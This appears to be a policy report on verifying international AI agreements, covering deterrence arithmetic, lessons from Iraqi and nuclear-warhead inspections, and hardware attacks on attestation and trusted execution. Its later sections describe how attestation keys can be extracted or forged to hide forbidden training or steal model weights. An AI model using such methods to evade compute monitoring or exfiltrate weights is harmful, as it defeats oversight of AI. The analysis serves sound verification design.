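This applies to both a cheating prover and a spying verifier. A prover that trains a forbidden model risks sanctions or a rival resuming its own program. A verifier that hides a transmitter in a power meter risks having its inspectors expelled and losing an agreement it presumably wanted. The prover can raise the verifier's risk by examining the equipment and monitoring everything that leaves it.

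But the condition is harder to meet for theft. A prover caught halfway through a forbidden training run can lose most of what it hoped for, but a spy who has copied the model weights still has them after being punished. Aumann and Lindell remark that bank robbers would be less deterred if they could keep the money after getting caught. Suppose the penalty is 100 and the gain is 40. If the cheater keeps the gain even when caught, deterrence needs a detection chance above 40%. If the cheater loses the gain, 29% is enough. If the gain is 150, a detection chance above 60% still deters a cheater who would lose it, but even certain detection doesn't deter one who would keep it.

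Theft can also be harder to catch than secret training because it can take much less time. Suppose each week brings an independent 5% chance that someone discovers the misconduct. A secret training run that lasts 26 weeks then has a 74% chance of being discovered. A thief with a fast connection could copy the weights in under half an hour and finish before the next check. If the connection were so slow that copying took six months, the theft would be about as likely to be discovered as the training run. Limiting outgoing bandwidth can therefore restore some deterrence where the penalty is large enough, though it does little to protect algorithms.

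If a state believes that stealing a model would decide its rivalry with another state, it may accept any penalty that state could realistically impose. The prover then has to make the theft physically difficult or keep the weights away from the verifier's equipment.

### The attribution problem

A penalty also requires knowing whom to punish. Harack and colleagues argue that cyberattacks are so much more common than wars partly because the threat of punishment is less credible. A state that invades another can expect the victim to know who did it and fight back, but the victim of a cyberattack often can't tell who was responsible.

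The expected penalty for stealing through a verification mechanism should therefore be the penalty multiplied by the chance that the prover detects the theft and the chance that it can then identify the culprit. If the prover would notice 80% of thefts but could trace only a quarter of those to the verifier, a verifier that steals has a 20% risk of punishment. A third state might prefer to attack through the verifier's equipment, because the prover would suspect the verifier first.

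Hardware faults create a similar difficulty for the verifier. Coe and Vaynman assume that monitoring may miss cheating but never produces a false alarm, whereas real equipment will produce some. Suppose a verifier checks 100,000 records a month and one honest record in 10,000 fails because of a hardware error. It would see about ten failures in an average month, and often seven or thirteen. Two more failures caused by cheating would be hard to notice, and the prover could blame them on the equipment. If the verifier treated every failure as a violation, the agreement would collapse within weeks. Baker and colleagues list ambiguous findings and attribution among the broader challenges for verification, though they think these may be manageable.

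A verifier may be certain that someone cheated but unable to convince anyone else. This happens in the basic covert model, where the honest party can't prove the cheating to a judge. According to *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015), this prevents such protocols from being used in many practical settings. In *Calling Out Cheaters*, Asharov and Orlandi had already proposed a solution in which detecting cheating also produces a certificate that anyone can check. The certificate reveals nothing about the honest party's data, and a malicious party can't forge one to frame an innocent party. They expected the fear of public exposure to deter cheating even when the chance of detection is small.

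A signed log from the prover's chips could play the same role in an AI agreement, as long as nobody has stolen the signing key. Theft of model weights is again the harder case, because the thief doesn't sign the copy.

### A decision rule

The parties should add a verification mechanism only if the extra detection is worth more than the extra expected loss from breaches plus the cost of the mechanism. In symbols, with Δ for the change that the mechanism brings about:

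Δ(chance of detection) × value of detection > Δ(chance of breach) × loss from a breach + cost

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Each layer of verification detects a violation with probability 0.5, independently of the others, and adds a 0.01 chance of a breach. Certain detection has a value of 100, and a breach has a value of −500. For now, the example ignores the cost of the layers themselves.

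| Layers | Chance of detection | Value the last layer adds | Chance of breach | Expected loss the last layer adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 | 1.0% | 5.0 |
| 2 | 75% | 25 | 2.0% | 5.0 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 12.5 | 3.0% | 4.9 |
| 4 | 93.75% | 6.25 | 3.9% | 4.9 |
| 5 | 96.9% | 3.1 | 4.9% | 4.8 |

The benefit of adding a layer exceeds the risk up to the fourth layer, but not for the fifth. Each new layer can only catch violations that all the others missed, so it adds half the benefit of the previous layer, while the risk it adds hardly changes. The fourth layer's benefit exceeds its risk by only 1.4, so three layers would be better if installing and running the fourth cost more than that on the same scale.

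Changing one assumption at a time, and again ignoring costs, gives quite different answers:

| Assumption changed | Layers that pay | Chance of detection | Chance of breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 93.75% | 3.9% |
| A breach costs as much as detection is worth | 6 | 98.4% | 5.9% |
| A breach costs 20 times as much | 2 | 75% | 2.0% |
| Each layer adds a 0.1% chance of breach | 7 | 99.2% | 0.7% |
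| Each layer adds a 5% chance of breach | 2 | 75% | 9.8% |
| Each layer detects 30% of violations | 6 | 88.2% | 5.9% |
| Each layer detects 90% of violations | 2 | 99% | 2.0% |

Two good layers detect more than six weak ones, with about a third of the risk. If the harm from a breach were more than 50 times the benefit of detection, even the first layer in the original example would not be worth adding. This could be true for a prover whose cluster holds military secrets.

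The rule becomes less reliable near the point where deterrence begins. Suppose cheating stops being worthwhile at a 95% chance of detection. With four layers, it would still be slightly worthwhile. A fifth would raise the chance of detection to the threshold and might prevent the violation, so it would be worth far more than the 3.1 in the table. The parties should therefore also compare whole packages, including no verification at all.

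The verifier and the prover will also disagree about the inputs, because the verifier gets most of the benefit from detection and the prover bears most of the loss from a breach. In a reciprocal agreement, each state is both verifier and prover, so it can accept exposure of its own clusters in return for knowledge of the other's. A company gets no such knowledge from its regulator, so the regulator may have to offer something else, such as help with security or a share of the costs.

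### Correlated failures

The example optimistically assumes that the layers fail independently. A prover might defeat several mechanisms by stealing one signing key that they all rely on, and it evades every device in the declared building if it moves its work to a hidden site.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the prover has a method that defeats all layers at once. Otherwise, each layer detects a violation with probability 0.625, so a single layer still detects 50% of violations overall. Two layers detect 69%, three detect 76% and four detect 78%. With the other numbers unchanged, the third layer is worth adding but the fourth isn't, since it adds 2.6 in value and 4.9 in expected loss. Detection can't exceed 80%, however many layers the parties add.

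An experiment with AI software shows that repeating a check can add little. In *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026), a dishonest recorder submitted confident but wrong answers as if they were the system's real output. The check caught the recorder in 3 of 29 trials (10%) with a sample of one, and in 2 of 29 (7%) with a sample of five. The difference of one trial means little, but five independent checks, each with a 10% chance of catching the recorder, would have caught it 41% of the time. The experiment concerned records of AI workflows rather than data center equipment, so it supports only the general point.

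Baker and colleagues also argue that a prover has to get around only one part of the verification task and will choose the part where it is least likely to get caught, so the chance of detecting a violation is roughly that of the weakest part. Suppose four layers give a 94% chance of detecting cheating in declared data centers, but intelligence agencies have only a 40% chance of finding a hidden one. The overall chance is then about 40%, and a fifth layer in the declared data centers would add risk while barely improving detection. This simplification leaves out violations split across several parts and the extra cost of building in secret. Still, the rule should be based on the change in detection for the whole agreement, and the parties may do better to spend the money on finding hidden sites.

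Breaches can be correlated too, with mixed effects. If all the devices come from one supplier, a flaw in one is probably present in all of them, so each further device adds less to the chance of a breach. If half of each layer's 1% risk comes from such a shared flaw, the fifth layer in the original example adds an expected loss of only about 2.5 and becomes worthwhile. But an attacker who found the flaw could enter through every device at once and would probably do more damage. The same flaw might also let a dishonest prover forge the readings of all five layers. Using different suppliers improves detection but gives attackers more separate ways in.

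### What nobody has measured

Nobody appears to have measured how often any of these mechanisms would detect a violation by a state that is trying to hide it, but some researchers have begun to calculate how much could go undetected. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) gives a worst-case bound on the hidden computation that power readings could miss if the verifier checks only those readings and the declared number format. Further checks tighten the bound, but some of the improvement depends on assumptions about the cheater's goals. Such a bound can't be converted into a probability of detection without knowing how the prover would behave.

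The chance that a mechanism leads to a breach is at least as uncertain, because few of the devices exist and none has been used for long in a hostile data center. If the 1% in the example is each layer's annual risk, four layers would have a 33% chance of at least one breach in ten years. Daley mentions recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but this doesn't establish how much a whole agreement would leak to a rival state. There are also no figures for how strongly failures are correlated, or how often a victim could prove who was responsible.

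The cost of training only partly measures the loss from a breach. A rival might value a frontier model's weights at many times what they cost to make, and a leaked algorithm has no comparable price.

Governments decide how much detection is worth partly on political grounds. In the nuclear test ban negotiations of early 1963, Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Daley notes that neither number came from a technical expert. In a later book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty from domestic political change can lead states to risk an agreement with intensive verification even though they expect deception. A government may therefore value detection differently after its leadership changes, even if the technology is the same.

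Joint tests could supply some of the technical inputs. Daley wants the parties to agree on threat models beforehand, have others replicate the results, and publish the ranges of uncertainty while keeping the methods of evasion secret. The parties can also use the rule to calculate the point at which a decision would change. In the original example, the fourth layer is worth adding as long as the harm from a breach is less than about 6.4 times the value of detection. Two governments that disagree about whether the ratio is two or five don't need to resolve that disagreement before installing the layer.

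## Evidence from nuclear and weapons inspections

Nobody can yet calculate how likely a verifier is to misuse its access to an AI cluster, but states have decades of experience letting rivals and international bodies into secret facilities. During weapons inspections in Iraq in the 1990s, a government reportedly used the inspection agency's monitoring equipment for its own spying. Nuclear weapons laboratories have spent more than thirty years looking for a device that can check a warhead without revealing its design. That search is probably the closest precedent for the electronics an AI agreement would need.

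### Spying through the inspections in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handled the nuclear work, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. The Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim later led a review of both. His report, *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (1999), lists among their powers full and free access at any time to any site, document or person they thought necessary. Iraq accepted these terms only after losing a war, and no state is likely to offer that much access to its data centers.

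With this access, UNSCOM accounted for 817 of the 819 missiles of forbidden range that Iraq had imported, and supervised or certified the disposal of over 88,000 chemical munitions. But it had little money or equipment of its own. *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review by its successor, UNMOVIC, reports that governments lent and paid almost all of UNSCOM's staff and supplied most of its technology free of charge. This created a strong perception that the United States, Iraq's main adversary, had influence over the inspections.

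UNSCOM's cameras eventually covered more than 300 sites. For the first three years, they recorded onto tapes that inspectors drove out to collect. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began radioing the images to Baghdad through a chain of relay stations. Gellman (1999) reported in The Washington Post that the American technicians who built and maintained the relays were intelligence operatives. They had hidden antennas in the stations to intercept the Iraqi army's microwave links, and had put some stations near important points in that network. His sources said that UNSCOM hadn't authorized this and got nothing from it.

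The antennas relied on the location of the relay stations and on the fact that radio equipment there would surprise nobody. They took nothing from the cameras, so encrypting the images or limiting what the relays could send to UNSCOM would not have protected Iraq. The opportunity arose when UNSCOM replaced the tapes with a live link, which gave inspectors a faster view of the sites but required someone to install and service radio equipment across the country.

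Gellman relied on documents and unnamed officials, and the US government neither confirmed nor denied the story. A White House spokesman told CBS News that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM (*Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*). Rolf Ekeus, who had led UNSCOM when it installed the relays, didn't believe the report. He told Gellman that Iraqi counterintelligence constantly took the stations apart and would have noticed anything that didn't belong. If Gellman's sources were right, a suspicious host repeatedly examined the equipment and either missed the antennas or didn't understand them.

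A second operation is better established. UNSCOM's leaders had approved intercepting radio traffic from Iraq's security services to find hidden weapons, and TIME reported that inspectors at first carried the radio scanners in backpacks. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* says the US government confirmed installing interception equipment at UNSCOM's request. The US government gave UNSCOM the material relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. The units that hid the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and press reports said the information helped the United States choose targets for its air strikes in December 1998. This is the danger in Coe and Vaynman's theory that monitoring one activity exposes another.

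American officials told Gellman that they had considered the risk of discrediting arms control but went ahead because they thought the stakes were high and discovery was unlikely. The covert adversary in the previous section reasons the same way. One official explained that they hadn't wanted to depend on a multinational body that might not keep operating. Because Washington already doubted that UNSCOM would last, the risk of losing it was a weak deterrent.

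The eavesdropping did leave traces. UNSCOM technicians noticed short radio bursts whenever American U-2 spy planes flew over, but couldn't identify the source. Britain intercepted a message in which an Iranian agent in Baghdad guessed that the Americans were running an intelligence operation from the UN building. It asked the US National Security Agency about the message in May 1997, apparently without getting an answer. The antennas became public knowledge only in March 1999, after the operation had ended.

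The revelations came too late to have caused the inspections to break down. Iraq banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, and the inspectors left in December, just before the air strikes. However, Iraq had accused UNSCOM of spying for years, and the revelations made it much harder to send UNSCOM back. According to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, the UN secretary-general and both UNSCOM chairmen feared damage to the verification of future agreements. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC in 1999, but UNMOVIC carried out no weapons inspections in Iraq until late 2002. According to UNMOVIC, Iraq resumed work on forbidden missiles during the gap in inspections.

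UNSCOM's successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), hired its staff on UN contracts and bought most of its own equipment. Its chairman, Hans Blix, promised that the commission would accept intelligence from governments but give them none. Trevor Findlay reports in Arms Control Today's *Looking Back* that UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in 111 days, and that Iraq didn't keep it out of any site. It is hard to say how much the reforms contributed to this, because American and British forces were preparing to invade at the time.

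### Seals, cameras and shared instruments

The IAEA has the most routine experience with leaving equipment in facilities that others control. At civilian nuclear sites, it seals containers and doors and installs cameras where operators move nuclear material. A seal shows inspectors at their next visit whether someone has opened the container or door, but it doesn't keep anyone out. It works only if nobody can remove and replace it without leaving a mark. The cameras sit in housings designed to show tampering, and they sign their images so that inspectors can detect later changes.

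The IAEA also shares some instruments with facility operators or other inspectorates, such as the European Union's. Joint use saves money and puts fewer devices in the facility. But the agency must still be able to reach its own conclusions, so it needs a way to authenticate data from a device that someone else may control. A valid signature on an image doesn't prove that the camera had a clear view, or that the signing key is still secret.

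These methods mainly protect the inspector against a cheating host, but in the Iraqi case the host also needed protection from the inspector. Amorim's panel recommended setting specifications for all monitoring equipment, including its power units, having qualified people maintain it, and procuring new technology independently. For a data center, this would mean letting the prover see a device's full design before it arrives and control who services it. If Gellman's account is correct, the maintenance visits deserved as much attention as the equipment.

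### The information barrier

All nuclear weapons contain radioactive material, so a radiation detector can help confirm that an object awaiting dismantlement is a real warhead. But the full measurement would also reveal details of the design. An information barrier is a measuring system that processes the secret data internally and shows only whether the object passed, perhaps with a red or green light. The warhead's owner, called the host in this field, corresponds to the prover, and the inspector corresponds to the verifier.

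Some barriers check agreed attributes, such as a minimum amount of plutonium. Others compare the object with a template, a stored measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. The template is itself secret, so someone has to guard it between inspections.

If the inspector brings the device, the host will worry that it keeps a copy of the measurement in spare memory, or leaks it through a radio signal or the timing of the light. If the host builds the device, the inspector will worry about a hidden switch that turns the light green for a dummy. The host may let the inspector take the device apart before the measurement, but someone could swap a part afterwards, so the inspector will want to examine it again when the measurement is over. By then the device has held secret data, so the host won't hand it over.

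*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) concludes that thirty years of research had not produced a system that the host would allow to measure classified objects and that also gave the inspector high confidence in the result. It attributes this failure to a lack of trust in the electronics.

An inspector can't verify a computer's software by asking the computer for the software's hash, because a compromised computer will display the expected value. *Cryptography for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) describes this problem and proposes a keyed hash, whose result depends on a key as well as on the software. The inspector compares the result with one from a trusted machine. If the inspector chooses a new key each time, the computer can't compute the answer in advance. But a computer with enough spare memory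 could keep a clean copy of the approved software to answer these checks, so the inspector also has to know what else is in the machine.

Most of the prototypes were too complicated for either side to understand fully. One American system from around 2000 used four computers to collect data and a fifth to combine it, and its successor ran a version of Windows XP. *Trusted Processor* (Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues, 2007) describes how a Russian weapons laboratory evaluated a processor that Sandia National Laboratories in the United States had designed for this purpose, then developed its own. *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2023) still gives complexity as the reason such systems are hard for either side to approve.

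The slow progress may also have a political cause. No treaty has yet required inspectors to authenticate warheads in this way, so governments have had little reason to settle for an imperfect device.

### Random selection and old processors

The host can address the trust problem by producing several identical devices and letting the inspector choose which to use and which to take home. The ones taken home are never used on a warhead, so the inspector can dismantle them freely. Suppose there are ten devices, and the inspector uses one and opens five others. If the host has rigged one of the ten, there is a 10% chance that the inspector uses it and a 50% chance that it is among those opened. If the host has rigged all ten, the inspector will use a rigged device but will also have five to examine.

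Random selection works only if the inspector can recognize a rigged device. A malicious function hidden in a modern chip might go unnoticed even if every device contained it. Kütt and Glaser therefore built an information barrier around the 6502, a 1970s processor with about 4,200 transistors, compared with billions in today's chips. Enthusiasts have mapped its whole circuit from photographs. Its designers couldn't have planned a backdoor for warhead inspections, because nobody had thought of using it that way, and it has very little capacity for hidden software.

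The prototype ran on an Apple IIe home computer with two added circuit boards. It counted 262,144 gamma rays per measurement, sorted them into 12 energy ranges and compared the result with a template using a simple statistical test. A measurement takes two to three minutes at the count rate expected in an inspection. The spectra were essentially as good as those from a modern detector, and the system could detect subtle differences between radioactive sources. However, the sources were ordinary laboratory samples, and the trust argument was not tested.

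Manufacturers still make the 6502, and engineers have copied it onto modern programmable chips, so a cheating host might substitute a modern imitation with extra functions. The inspector would therefore have to authenticate the old chip too, though this should be much easier than searching a modern processor for a backdoor.

### Comparison without measurement

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) describes a method designed to avoid recording the secret at all. It applies the idea of a zero-knowledge proof from cryptography, which convinces someone that a claim is true while revealing nothing else, and here the claim is that two objects are identical.

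The detectors are containers of gel in which neutrons produce small bubbles. Suppose the neutron source would make 1,200 bubbles in each detector if nothing stood in the way. At one position, the host knows that a real warhead lets through enough neutrons for 700 bubbles, so it secretly preloads that detector with 500. It preloads the other detectors in the same way, bringing each expected total to 1,200. When the inspector exposes the detectors behind a real warhead, each one ends up with about 1,200 bubbles, the same number a detector with no preload would show if no object were there. The inspector could have predicted this result and so learns nothing about the design.

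A cheating host could preload the detectors to match a dummy. The host therefore has to bring two sets of detectors, and the inspector decides at random which to use on the test object and which on a reference warhead known to be genuine. If the host has prepared one set for the dummy, the inspector has a 50% chance of putting it behind the real warhead and getting an uneven pattern. In slides on the method, Glaser (2015) gives the inspector's confidence as 50% after one round and 95% after five. Cheating also risks exposing the host's secrets, because an uneven pattern may reveal something about the warhead.

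The 2014 results were calculations, but Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested the idea experimentally in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, using two-inch cubes of steel and aluminum in place of a warhead. When the test object matched the reference, the bubble counts varied only as much as chance would predict. The detectors clearly revealed when the pattern was reversed or a steel cube was added or missing. Replacing a steel cube with an aluminum one was harder to detect. Chance alone would produce a deviation that large about 1.3% of the time, so Philippe and colleagues suggested a stricter test or more repetitions.

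The tests used only one orientation, one neutron energy and no nuclear material. Secrecy depends on the host measuring the reference accurately, because errors in that measurement could gradually leak information if inspectors checked many genuine warheads. It also requires that the inspector have no way to measure the detectors other than counting bubbles.

Kemp and colleagues proposed a related method in 2016. It uses gamma rays at energies that particular isotopes absorb and re-emit, which makes it better at detecting a substitute material. The host adds a foil of secret composition, so the detector records the foil and the warhead together. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes a laboratory demonstration of this previously theoretical approach. In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification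 system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019), Engel and Danagoulian showed experimentally that a version with neutrons is feasible.

Any method that compares an object with a reference fails if the reference is fake. The usual proposal is for inspectors to pick a warhead at random from a deployed missile as the reference, assuming that a state wouldn't arm its missiles with dummies.

### What carries over to AI clusters

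UNMOVIC's precautions should work in a data center too. The verifying body can employ its own inspectors, buy its own equipment and refuse to pass information to governments. UNMOVIC found that teams from many countries made it impossible for Iraq to accuse all of them of hidden agendas. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* similarly suggests that a prover could require inspectors of diverse backgrounds who watch each other.

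Random selection is also easy to transfer to AI clusters. If an agreement needed 1,000 network taps, the supplier could deliver 1,100, and the prover and verifier could each choose 50 to take apart. Both would still have to be able to recognize a malicious chip, but neither would have to release a device that had held secret data.

Some of the cryptography for tracking warheads may also be useful. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a system in which states commit to secret records and prove that these comply with a treaty. The system combines hash functions so that neither side has to rely entirely on the other's cryptography, and its prototype includes a Russian standard. A register of AI chips could work similarly. So far the system has run only in simulation, and inspectors would still have to check that the records match the physical objects.

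The volume of data is a greater obstacle. The Apple IIe prototype can handle at most about 20,000 gamma rays per second and stores each reading as one byte. A tap between servers or racks would receive around 100 gigabytes per second, five million times as much. A processor simple enough for both sides to understand therefore couldn't monitor a cluster's traffic. It might still be able to control the last step, where only a short answer leaves the evaluation environment.

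A warhead is also a static object with a fixed design, and the inspector needs only a yes-or-no answer about it. A cluster runs different code from day to day, so the verifier has to check it repeatedly, and no reference object exists for "a data center that isn't training a forbidden model". The bubble detectors work because the host knows in advance what the correct measurement will be. A similar method may work for a narrow claim, such as that a chatbot still uses the model that passed a safety test, but probably not for everything a cluster does in a month.

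An information barrier good enough for warheads may be too weak for a device that handles model weights. A spy who obtained a warhead's radiation signature would still need plutonium, factories and engineers to build the weapon, whereas stolen weights are the finished product. Theft of weights may also go unnoticed, because the owner's copy keeps working.

Espionage by verifiers could be easier to deter than it was in Iraq, because a state that joined an AI agreement voluntarily could leave after discovering it. But the threat of withdrawal would do little to deter a verifier that already doubted the arrangement would last, as Washington did in the 1990s.

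The long search for mutually trusted electronics is a reason not to make an AI agreement depend on them, even if politics caused part of the delay. Cankaya would treat a chip as untrusted, even after inspection, unless the side relying on it had made it, and proposes a system that can work without a chip both sides trust.

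## Laboratory attacks on attestation and server management hardware

An AI agreement that starts within a few years would probably have to use commercial security hardware, even if neither side fully trusts it. Many server processors already offer attestation and trusted execution environments, and most servers have a management controller. Researchers have attacked all of these in the laboratory, in one case with a device that cost less than 50 euros.

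A prover that obtains a processor's signing key by attacking the hardware can forge a report that the processor is running approved software when it is running something else. A spy who uses such an attack to read protected memory can steal customers' prompts, the keys to encrypted model weights or a verifier's confidential test questions. The same flaw often allows both forgery and theft.

### Attacks on encrypted memory

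A server processor keeps most of its working data in memory modules that plug into the motherboard. For a trusted execution environment, the processor encrypts the data before sending it to these modules, so anyone who taps the connection sees only ciphertext. Intel's SGX protects individual programs this way. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines, the simulated computers that cloud customers rent.

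In autumn 2025, two research groups published three attacks on this protection. Each attack uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. One group, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, developed Battering RAM. The other, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, developed WireTap and then extended it to newer servers in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, put the cost of the WireTap and Battering RAM interposers at $50 to $1,000.

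| Attack | Target | Access needed | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory | Physical access to the memory | Up to about $1,000 | Attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, also with DDR4 | Limited physical access to the motherboard | Under 50 euros | The ability to read and change protected memory |
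| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with the newer DDR5 | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys from Intel machines, signing keys from a virtual machine on AMD |

Physical attacks on memory used to look much more expensive. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that someone with physical access could learn which parts of memory a protected program was using. Chuang and colleagues cite a cost of around $170,000 for the equipment used in that work. They built their own equipment from secondhand parts and think a hobbyist could do the same.

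Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) relays a report that the TEE.fail attack takes three minutes and requires the attacker to compromise the operating system's kernel. An outside attacker would therefore need both physical access to the server and control of its kernel, which the server's owner already has.

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM to a shared weakness in memory encryption. As long as the key stays the same, identical data at the same memory address produces identical ciphertext, so an observer can recognize a repeated value without decrypting it. An earlier version of SGX for personal computers varied the encryption with every write. Intel dropped this feature when it brought SGX to servers, where it wanted to protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

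### What an attacker can do with an attestation key

The Intel machines that Chuang and colleagues attacked were fully updated and had Intel's highest trust status, so a verifier would have had no reason to reject them. With the keys they extracted, the researchers could sign a report about any software on any computer, even an unprotected one. The WireTap team had taken attestation keys from older servers and told The Hacker News (2025) that any hacker could use those keys to pose as genuine SGX hardware.

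Extracting the keys also defeated Nvidia's confidential computing, which is meant to keep data on its GPUs secret. SecurityWeek reported that an attacker with the keys could run AI workloads without any of the promised protection. Chuang and colleagues presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, and both applications they tested accepted it, including an interface for a language model. They don't report taking a key from the Nvidia chip itself. The failure was in the link between the GPU's signed statement and the server presenting it, which depends on a trusted execution environment in the server's processor.

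A cheating prover could use such keys to keep sending the reports the verifier expects while the logging software is switched off. A register of processors would limit this, because the verifier would notice if hundreds of servers reported under one identity. The prover would need a key from every server it wanted to misuse. It would need about 250 keys to hide a tenth of the 20,000 GPUs in the example data center, assuming eight GPUs per server. Extracting them at three minutes each would take 12.5 hours, plus the time to open the servers and set up the equipment.

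Inspectors might find no evidence of an attack afterwards. Their chance of catching altered chips in a random sample depends on the attacker leaving damage, and KU Leuven says that Battering RAM leaves no trace. The parties would therefore have to seal the servers or film everyone who opens one. Technicians open servers for repairs every day, so the verifier would need to check many innocent openings. If the verifier discovered that the prover had extracted a key, it would also have to doubt the processor's earlier reports, because it might not know when the extraction happened.

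### From forged reports to stolen secrets

The same access can expose secrets directly. Chuang and colleagues took a private key from one computer in Secret, a blockchain network meant to keep transactions confidential. This gave them the master key shared by all the network's validating computers, so breaking into one machine exposed everyone's data. An AI cluster in which every server used the same key to decrypt the model weights would have a similar weakness.

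They also extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's recent Zen 5 processors. AMD had added a feature that hides ciphertext from malicious software, but it didn't stop someone reading the memory connection itself.

None of the three attacks reads the fast memory inside a GPU's package, where an interposer made for a memory module wouldn't fit. But a thief may not need to read that memory to steal a model's weights. If the developer sends them to any machine with a valid attestation, a thief can request them using a forged one. The forgery then harms the developer rather than the verifier.

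The verifier's secrets are also at risk. If the testing institute in the earlier example loaded its questions into a trusted execution environment on the prover's server, the prover could open the server and read them. Running the test on a computer that neither side can open alone would be safer.

### Why chipmakers exclude physical attacks

Intel doesn't plan to enter WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalog of security flaws. In 2021 it said that its server memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against someone with physical access, and no protection against altered or replayed data. In its announcement on the later attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel said the exclusion still applies.

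AMD also excluded physical attacks in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and planned no mitigations. It gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, a reply to researchers who included members of the Battering RAM team. According to Wombatech (2025), Nvidia excludes physical attacks too, and none of the three companies states the exclusion prominently.

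Excluding physical attacks makes sense for the customers these products were designed for. The primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) points out that the cloud company usually both houses the hardware and runs the software that manages customers' virtual machines. The security model assumes that the company may act maliciously through that software but won't attack the hardware. A bank that rents a server can worry about a dishonest administrator without expecting the cloud company to attach an interposer to the machine.

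The verifier of an AI agreement can't assume that the server is physically secure, because the prover owns the hardware and is the party under suspicion. The attestation report is reliable only if the owner hasn't tampered with the server, which the verifier can't independently check. The primer argues that the 2025 attacks confirm the decision to leave physical attacks outside the security model. This is a fair defense of a cloud product, but it is also a good reason not to rely on the product alone when the prover is a state.

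Chuang and colleagues found a similar mismatch in blockchain services that let anyone add a computer from anywhere if it presents a valid attestation. The designers had chosen trusted execution environments so that users wouldn't have to trust the operators, but the chipmakers' guarantee depended on trusting them. The researchers showed that a dishonest operator of one such service, BuilderNet, which handles millions of dollars a month, could extract its configuration secrets and profit by trading ahead of users without being noticed.

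### Fixes and substitutes

Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't fix the encryption in existing processors with an update, and they expect interposer attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Sakurai likewise considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a robust hardware fix.

Some partial defenses exist. Intel recommends an integrity mode on its newer processors, which can help against attacks like Battering RAM that redirect memory addresses. Intel doesn't claim that the mode stops TEE.fail, which only needs to read memory traffic. AMD has sometimes fixed issues that it considered outside its threat model. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates for one of them. A government that buys many processors, or makes them a condition of a treaty, could perhaps persuade a chipmaker to fix such issues more often.

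The main substitute has been to prove who controls a machine. In Sakurai's design, an organization signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each of its processors. The verifier checks that the identifier in the attestation matches a certificate, and this check adds about five milliseconds. An attacker who has extracted a key from a server at home can no longer pass that server off as one in a well-guarded data center. Intel offers a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD has one for cloud companies.

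Sakurai's design does not address attackers with physical access to the organization's machines. It would help a developer that wants to send its weights only to a particular cloud company. It would prove to a verifier in an AI agreement that the processor belongs to the prover, but the prover is the party that might attack it. Location checks that rely on attestation have the same limitation, because a prover with the attestation key could sign the answers from another location.

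### Attacks through software alone

The owner may be able to forge attestation reports without opening the server. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, attacked AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. They obtained the secret from which the processor derives its attestation keys, which let them forge reports for any firmware version. They needed full control of the server's software and had to replace its firmware, which they did through the management controller. The experiment needed no special hardware apart from the server.

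AMD designed these keys to prevent this kind of deception. A processor running old, vulnerable firmware should only be able to produce the keys for that version or earlier ones, so a verifier can tell that the firmware is out of date. With the underlying secret, the attacker can produce the keys for every version.

AMD says in *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) that firmware from 2021 onward blocks the first step of the attack. The company saw no need to act on the second step, because it depends on the first. Installing the update may be enough for an owner who wants a secure server, but Shen and Qin point out that the processor's permanent startup code doesn't stop anyone from going back to the older firmware. A cheating prover could do that and report that it was running the latest version. The verifier's best response might be to reject attestations from this generation of processors.

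Tom's Hardware reported another attack, Fabricked, in which a malicious cloud host could read the memory of protected virtual machines and forge attestation reports. The host needed control of the motherboard's startup firmware, which a server's owner normally has. This time AMD issued fixes. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists updates from December 2025 and the value that appears in an updated processor's attestation, so a verifier can require the update. On a Milan processor, however, a prover with the stolen secret could forge that value too.

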